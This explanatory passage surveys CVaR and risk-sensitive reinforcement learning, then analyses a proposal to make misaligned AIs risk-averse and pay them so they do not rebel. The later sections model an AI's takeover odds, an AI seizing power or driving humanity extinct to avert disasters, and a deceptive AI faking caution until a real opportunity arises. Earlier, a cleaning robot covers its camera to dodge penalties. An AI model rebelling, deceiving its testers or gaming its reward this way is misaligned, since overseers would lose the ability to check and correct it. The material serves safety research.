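Static and iterated CVaR give very different values in the earlier example of three coin tosses with α = 0.5. The number of heads has a static CVaR of 0.75. Iterated CVaR applies CVaR at every step to the value of what follows, so it counts only the worse side of each toss and gives 0.

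A decision problem in Gagne and Dayan's *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) distinguishes all three approaches at α = 0.1. At the start, the agent can accept a sure −4 or continue. Continuing returns 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a state B. There the agent chooses between a safe 0 and a gamble that usually returns 1 but has about a 10 per cent chance of −2. Either choice in B also carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of −5, which occurs after three unlucky moves in a row.

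| Approach | Choice at the start | Choice in B | Static CVaR of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best static CVaR | Continue | Gamble | about 0.6 |
| Highest CVaR at each step | Continue | Safe 0 | just below 0 |
| Best iterated CVaR | Sure −4 | (never reached) | −4 |

Measured from the start, the worst tenth of runs are exactly those that reach B. Static CVaR therefore equals the mean return in B, so it favors the gamble, which has the higher mean. An agent that recomputes its CVaR on arriving in B considers only the worst tenth of what follows, so it prefers the safe 0. Under iterated CVaR, the −5 is the worst tenth at each of four successive chance moves, so the risky option is still valued at −5 at the start. The agent therefore prefers the sure −4, even though the chance of −5 is only one in 10,000.

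Advocates of iterated CVaR value its consistency, because the agent never has a reason to abandon its original plan and can plan from the current state alone. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) says the main drawback of static risk is that it lacks this consistency, and a drawback of iterated risk is that it compounds bad outcomes at every step. For example, with 100 coin flips at α = 0.5, the worst half of runs average about 46 heads, but the iterated CVaR is 0.

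Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, add that iterated risk need not measure the lower tail of the overall return, which makes its policies harder to interpret. This is a serious problem for a designer who has to choose α, because the same α means something different in a run of 10 steps than in a run of 1,000, and dividing a task into shorter time steps can make the agent more pessimistic. Under static CVaR, α keeps its meaning however many steps there are, and tracking a target restores consistency. But static CVaR can still make an agent gamble after bad luck, as in state B, and a designer who wants caution from every state onwards may reasonably object.

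Lim and Malik's correction is meant to optimize static CVaR. The agent tracks a target, as in Bäuerle and Ott's method, and chooses the action whose learned distribution has the smallest expected shortfall below it. They showed that the optimal policy is a fixed point of the new update, so an agent that has found it will keep it, but this doesn't guarantee that the agent will find it. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, point out that the update's behaviour is generally unknown for non-optimal policies. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) objects that Lim and Malik did not prove convergence, and that the agent has to take its target from a distribution it is still learning.

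### Algorithms from 2026

Tracking a target makes learning difficult in practice because the agent gets no signal until the penalty at the end of the run, and that penalty is zero in most runs.

Kim and Min (2026), in *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning*, spread the learning signal over the run by learning two functions. One predicts the probability that the run will end in the tail, and the other predicts the remaining return, counted only if it does. Each reward counts as it arrives, weighted by the predicted probability. The agent also starts training episodes with randomly varied targets, so that it sees the results of both risky and cautious behavior.

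They tested the algorithm on a small decision tree and on an 8-by-10 grid with obstacles, where 30 per cent of moves go in an unintended direction. The table shows the CVaR at α = 0.1.

| Task | Risk-neutral policy | Predictive CVaR Q-learning | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.96 | 2.45 | 2.50 |
| Grid | −58.37 | −55.84 | −53.34 |

The algorithm achieved about 90 per cent of the possible improvement in the tree, but only half in the grid. Without pretraining with a risk-neutral policy, the grid agent failed to learn a good route even with varied targets. Kim and Min attribute this failure to blindness to success.

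Muni and colleagues solve the same problem with a single function. At every step, their agent receives the amount by which the latest reward reduced its shortfall. If the target is 10 and the first reward is 4, the shortfall drops from 10 to 6 and the agent receives 4. Once it has met the target, further gains earn nothing. They proved that value iteration with these rewards converges from any bounded starting values, whereas the only bounded solution to the original equation is zero everywhere, which gives no basis for choosing an action. One computation covers all risk levels, with an error that depends on how finely the algorithm divides the range of targets.

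Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, return to the policy gradient. CVaR is the average of the value-at-risk over all levels from 0 to α, so they can add this average to the objective without changing the goal. Because value-at-risk allows step-by-step planning, the added term lets the policy learn from every episode. Whether the method's updates converge from an arbitrary starting point is still an open question.

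Luo and Delage compared methods on a maze, a simulated moon landing and a balancing pendulum, using 10 random seeds and only 20 episodes per update. In the maze, at α = 0.1, the standard CVaR gradient could learn from only two episodes per update, and it failed. A policy-gradient predecessor of Kim and Min's algorithm eventually failed there too. A third method, which caps high returns so that all episodes can contribute, reached high returns but did not find the safe path on every seed. The new method found the safe path quickly and reliably. In the landing task, at α = 0.2, it was the only method that almost always landed on the safe side.

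In all three tasks, the danger is random noise that averages zero and affects every visit to a marked region. An agent encounters this noise within its first few episodes there, so the results show faster learning about common risks, but the tasks do not test rare ones.

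## Whether risk aversion protects against catastrophe

In the experiments described so far, the designers built the hazard into the simulator, subtracted reward for it and let the agent encounter it often. Risk aversion works under those conditions. The 2015 CVaR planner, for example, crashed far less often than the risk-neutral planner. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar gain for text. It compares ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on scores for its answers, with a risk-averse version. The risk-averse model earned a higher average reward than every baseline on the lowest-scoring prompts.

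Catastrophes seldom meet those conditions. Some are too rare to appear in training, and the designer never thought of others. An AI might also cause one deliberately, and caution about task return does little to prevent that.

### Accidents and the 1/α limit

CVaR raises the weight of any event by a factor of at most 1/α, a limit that Godbout and Durand describe as a budget. At α = 0.05, the maximum factor is 20. Suppose an action carries a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000. That chance lowers the mean return by 0.001 and the CVaR by at most 0.02. If the action also adds 0.03 to the return of every run, an agent that maximizes CVaR will take it.

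For a hazard this rare, CVaR has the same effect as keeping the mean and raising the penalty from 1,000 to 20,000. But with CVaR the designer doesn't have to say which event deserves the larger penalty, because the extra weight goes to whatever falls in the worst 5 per cent. Setting α to one in a million would give the event full weight, but the objective would then be close to the worst-case rule, and the amount of data needed grows at least in proportion to 1/α.

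An agent that learns from samples may never encounter the hazard. In 100,000 training runs, the chance of seeing an event that occurs in one run in a million is about 10 per cent, and raising that to 95 per cent takes about three million runs. If the event never occurs in training, no choice of α makes the agent avoid it. The same is true if the agent plans with a model that assigns the event zero probability.

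CVaR also gives no weight to harm that the reward leaves out. If a delivery robot loses no reward for injuring a bystander, CVaR does not count the injury as a bad outcome. Risk aversion can even make a badly designed reward more dangerous. Suppose a cleaning robot loses reward for every spill its camera records. Cleaning returns 12 in 95 per cent of runs and −8 in the rest, while covering the camera always returns 10. A risk-neutral robot cleans, because the mean return is 11. At α = 0.05 the CVaR of cleaning is −8, so a risk-averse robot covers the camera.

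Designers have remedies for these gaps, but most of them work equally well without CVaR:

- **Larger penalties.** Raising the penalty from 1,000 to 1,000,000 increases the event's effect on CVaR from 0.02 to 20. It would also increase the effect on the mean a thousandfold. It achieves nothing if the event never appears in training.
- **Deliberate sampling.** With importance sampling, a simulator that produces the event in 1 per cent of runs will show it about 1,000 times in 100,000. The agent then knows about the hazard, but once the algorithm has corrected for the oversampling, the 1/α limit still applies.
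- **Hard constraints.** A rule can reject any policy whose chance of a crash exceeds one in ten million, however much the policy gains elsewhere. Confirming this by testing alone takes about 30 million runs without a crash, at 95 per cent confidence.

All three require the designer to name the hazard. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter tried to remove that requirement in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their idealised agent applies the robust-MDP rule to the most plausible of many possible models of the world, and it can defer to a human mentor. Under an assumption about which models the agent considers, they proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, not cause an event of a kind that has never happened before, even if nobody told it which events to avoid. This is the only one of these remedies aimed at unforeseen disasters, but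 it is a theoretical construction that nobody could run at scale.

### Paying a misaligned AI not to rebel

A misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, may want something other than a high task return. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes making such an AI risk-averse about its own resources, such as money and computing power. Developers would pay AIs for their work and, after some vetting, let them spend the money as they like, so a misaligned AI would have something to lose by rebelling.

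The target utility function is exponential, u(w) = 1 − exp(−aw), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay. In the main example, a = 0.01. The AI believes that rebelling has a 50 per cent chance of winning it the universe and otherwise leaves it with nothing. It believes that if it cooperates, there is a 51 per cent chance that humans will pay it x dollars, and otherwise it will get nothing.

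Utility is at most 1, so the expected utility of rebellion is at most 0.5. The expected utility of cooperation is 0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)), which passes 0.5 when x is about $394. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, this is equivalent to about 10 cents a day. A risk-neutral AI with the same beliefs would demand 98 per cent of the universe to cooperate.

In general, if p is the chance of payment and q the chance of a successful takeover, the offer must exceed

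(1/a) · log(p / (p − q))

With q = 0.5, an offer of $82 is enough when p = 0.9, and $622 is enough even when p = 0.501. If p is no greater than q, no offer is large enough.

CVaR handles the same choice badly:

| Objective | Cooperate for $394 | Rebel | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $201 | 1/2 of the universe | Rebel |
| CVaR, α = 0.6 | $72 | 1/6 of the universe | Rebel |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | $7.88 | $0 | Cooperate |
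| CVaR, α = 0.4 | $0 | $0 | Neither |
| Exponential utility, a = 0.01 | 0.5001 | 0.5000 | Cooperate |

At α = 0.5, the worst half of outcomes from rebellion are all failures, while the worst half from cooperation include a 1 per cent chance of payment. At α = 0.4, both tails contain only zeros, so CVaR rates the two options equally. Slightly above 0.5, the tail for rebellion includes a small chance of taking over the universe, which outweighs any salary. CVaR therefore favours cooperation only when α is above 0.49 and no higher than 0.5. To set α within this range, the developer would have to know the AI's private estimate of its chances almost exactly.

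The coefficient a leaves far more room for error. At a = 0.000001, the AI is nearly risk-neutral about gambles of $1,000, and the necessary offer rises to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day. Forethought considers that affordable for a very capable AI. Too much risk aversion is also a problem, because at a = 0.1 the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than take a 51 per cent chance of $394.

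### Why exponential utility

Forethought compares exponential utility with two other forms of risk aversion. Under constant relative risk aversion, an agent's caution depends on the share of its wealth at stake. Under rank-dependent utility, the weight of an outcome depends on how it ranks among the possible outcomes. CVaR is a special case of rank-dependent utility.

Exponential utility always has an upper limit, so no prize, however large, can outweigh a sufficiently better chance of a modest payment. An agent with exponential utility also stays equally cautious as its wealth grows. For example, an agent with logarithmic utility, a common case of constant relative risk aversion, refuses a coin flip that wins $150 or loses $100 when it has $200, but accepts it when it has $1 million. An exponential agent with a = 0.01 refuses the flip at any level of wealth, so an AI with this utility would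 not become bolder as it saved its salary. Trainers can also tell which choice to reward without knowing how much the AI owns or expects to receive.

The remaining advantage of exponential utility is stability. An agent with exponential utility maximises expected utility, so nobody can exploit it through a series of trades that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. If it refuses each of a set of independent gambles, it also refuses the whole set, so it resists the argument that risks average out over many repetitions. Rank-dependent agents lack the protection against exploitation, and agents with constant relative risk aversion can be persuaded by the argument from repetition. A capable AI might still reason its way out of preferring a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of the universe, a preference that Forethought grants looks unwise, but several familiar reasons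 for abandoning it don't apply.

### Where the bargain could fail

The most serious limit is that an AI cannot be certain it will be paid. A guaranteed salary worth $800 gives the example AI a utility of 0.9997, so it would rebel only if its chance of success exceeded 99.97 per cent. But under the same formula, if the AI puts the chance of payment at 90 per cent, it rebels once its chance of success passes 90 per cent, however large the offer. Forethought accepts that extremely powerful AIs may reach this point. It hopes instead that developers could pay weaker AIs to reveal their misalignment and help align their successors.

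The approach then depends on the AI trusting the developer to pay. That trust is hard to earn because developers control nearly all the information an AI sees and make false offers when testing models. Forethought recommends public commitments and a long record of paying, which is practical because the sums are small. Trust also matters when outsiders try to hire the AI. Once an offer reaches several hundred dollars, a larger one barely matters to the AI, so an outsider has to be more believable than the developer.

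A risk-averse AI might also seize power to prevent disasters, because exponential utility gives large losses so much weight. Suppose an AI wants blue paperclips and hates red ones, and a dollar can make one blue paperclip or prevent one red one. There is a 20 per cent chance that 2,000 red paperclips will appear unless the AI takes over. A rebellion has an even chance of success, so attempting one halves that risk to 10 per cent.

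Cooperating leaves the risk at 20 per cent, but in just over half of those cases the AI has its $394 to spend on blue paperclips. The risk therefore splits into a 9.8 per cent chance of the full disaster and a 10.2 per cent chance of a softened one. The softened disaster counts about 2 per cent as much as the full one, so the total is equivalent to a 9.998 per cent chance of the full disaster, which makes cooperation narrowly the better choice.

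This calculation assumes that the AI can still receive and spend its pay after a disaster, which would not hold if a war destroyed the developer. The AI's obedience depends on the same assumption. If it expects to be able to use its pay in 90 per cent of disasters, it will follow instructions that multiply the risk of disaster by up to about 10. To follow an instruction that multiplies a tiny risk by 1,000, it must expect to be able to use its pay in more than 99.9 per cent of disasters. Forethought therefore advises against giving a risk-averse AI the sole goal of maximising welfare. Such an AI might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. Forethought considers obedience within fixed rules a safer goal.

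The AI might also want to take over to reduce uncertainty. Even small purchases have unpredictable long-term effects, and the world stays unpredictable under human control, whereas an AI in charge could make it more predictable. Forethought argues that a failed rebellion leaves the AI facing as much uncertainty as cooperation does. Under that assumption, if a successful takeover is worth 1,000 paperclips, the necessary payment rises from $392.95 to at most $393.18, however great the uncertainty.

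A related objection is that relying on the developer is also risky for the AI, because the developer may eventually go bankrupt or break its word. Over decades, that risk could exceed the one-time risk of an escape attempt. But the example AI cares almost entirely about its next $400, which it earns in 40 days at $10 a day. Distant risks therefore hardly affect its choice, while a failed escape would cost it that money almost immediately.

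Risk aversion could also delay takeover attempts until they are more likely to succeed. A risk-neutral AI might try with a 1 or 2 per cent chance of success and get caught, and a failed takeover attempt would alarm governments more than an AI that accepts a deal in a laboratory. However, some of these early attempts might succeed. Failed attempts can also be ambiguous, and a company can keep them quiet. Deals offer a test that anyone with access can repeat. The tester gives the AI $100, tells it to donate the money to a particular charity, promises that disobedience will have no consequences, and watches what it does. This would be useful evidence, but probably less persuasive than a failed takeover attempt. The training might also produce an AI too cautious to accept any deal.

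Critics also argue that risk aversion conflicts with good motives. An AI that runs a company or helps negotiate a slowdown in AI development has to take risks, and an AI that works for pay may do only as well as its employer can measure. The proposal, however, makes the AI risk-averse only about its own resources. Developers could pay an AI that starts with nothing $69 for a score of 50 per cent on a task, $230 for 90 per cent and $461 for 99 per cent. Its utility then equals its score, so it aims for the highest average score and is risk-neutral about the task. Forethought suggests using payments of this kind throughout reinforcement learning.

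Forethought suggests a deferred bonus for work that nobody can yet judge, such as alignment research. If the developer can evaluate the work in five years, the AI receives $633 instead of the $394. This gives the AI a reason to do work that will hold up later, provided it trusts people to pay once they no longer need its help. The problem of motives is smaller if developers train mainly for good values and use risk aversion only as a failsafe.

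### Evidence from written gambles

All of this assumes that developers can make an AI risk-averse when the stakes are enormous, even though they can safely train it only on small stakes. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark called RiskAverseOOD to test this. The researchers trained models on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered them astronomical prizes, with a safer "Cooperate" option and a riskier one that stood for rebellion. The table shows how often the language model Qwen3-8B cooperated at those stakes.

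| Training method | Rate of cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Fine-tuning on worked answers | about 70% |
| The same, with some questions where the best options tie | about 70% |
| Preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal signals as it runs | 39% |

The effect also appeared in larger and smaller models and in two other model families. The change is large for such simple training, but the models were choosing between written gambles, with no real money at stake and no opportunity to take over anything. Even a 70 per cent cooperation rate would be poor protection in practice, because if each choice were independent, a model would cooperate ten times in a row less than 3 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that risk aversion does not yet generalise "consistently enough to serve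 as a reliable failsafe".

Models might also learn the format of the questions instead of risk aversion. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to avoid this by never training on menus of numerical gambles. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character and gave it to a copy of the model. They then trained the original model, which did not see the description, to match the copy's responses to open-ended decisions.

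One study tested four models on a benchmark and on altered versions of it, for example with probabilities written in words or with choices made through a software tool. On the altered tests, the best character-trained versions of two Qwen models made the intended choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained on the benchmark's own format. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of character training, because the 90 and 95 per cent figures are each for the best of twelve versions. On two Gemma models, older methods did as well as character training or better, and the larger character-trained Gemma was too cautious on every question that tested its degree of risk aversion.

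As a side effect, character training made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards in questionnaires. If their actual behaviour changed in the same way, deferred bonuses would become more expensive. For an AI that discounted the future at 100 per cent a year instead of 10, the five-year bonus would have to be about $12,600 instead of $633. That is still affordable, but Dhoot and colleagues warn against using the training as a safety measure before researchers understand such effects.

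A deceptive AI could pass all these tests by making cautious choices until a real opportunity arose. Forethought argues that risk aversion is simple enough for an AI to learn before it becomes capable of such deception, and cites an experiment in which GPT-4o learned to make risk-averse choices from only 32 examples. The experiment shows how fast a finished model can pick up the behaviour, but not that a model still in training would acquire the preference before it learned to fake it.
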